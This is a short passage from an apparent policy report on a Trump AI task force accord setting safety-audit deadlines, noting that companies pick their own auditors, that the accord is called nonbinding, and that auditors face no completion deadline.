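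The companies will choose their own auditors, whereas Meta needed the Justice Department's consent to its choice of reviewer. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding but adds that the meeting gave it more weight. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.
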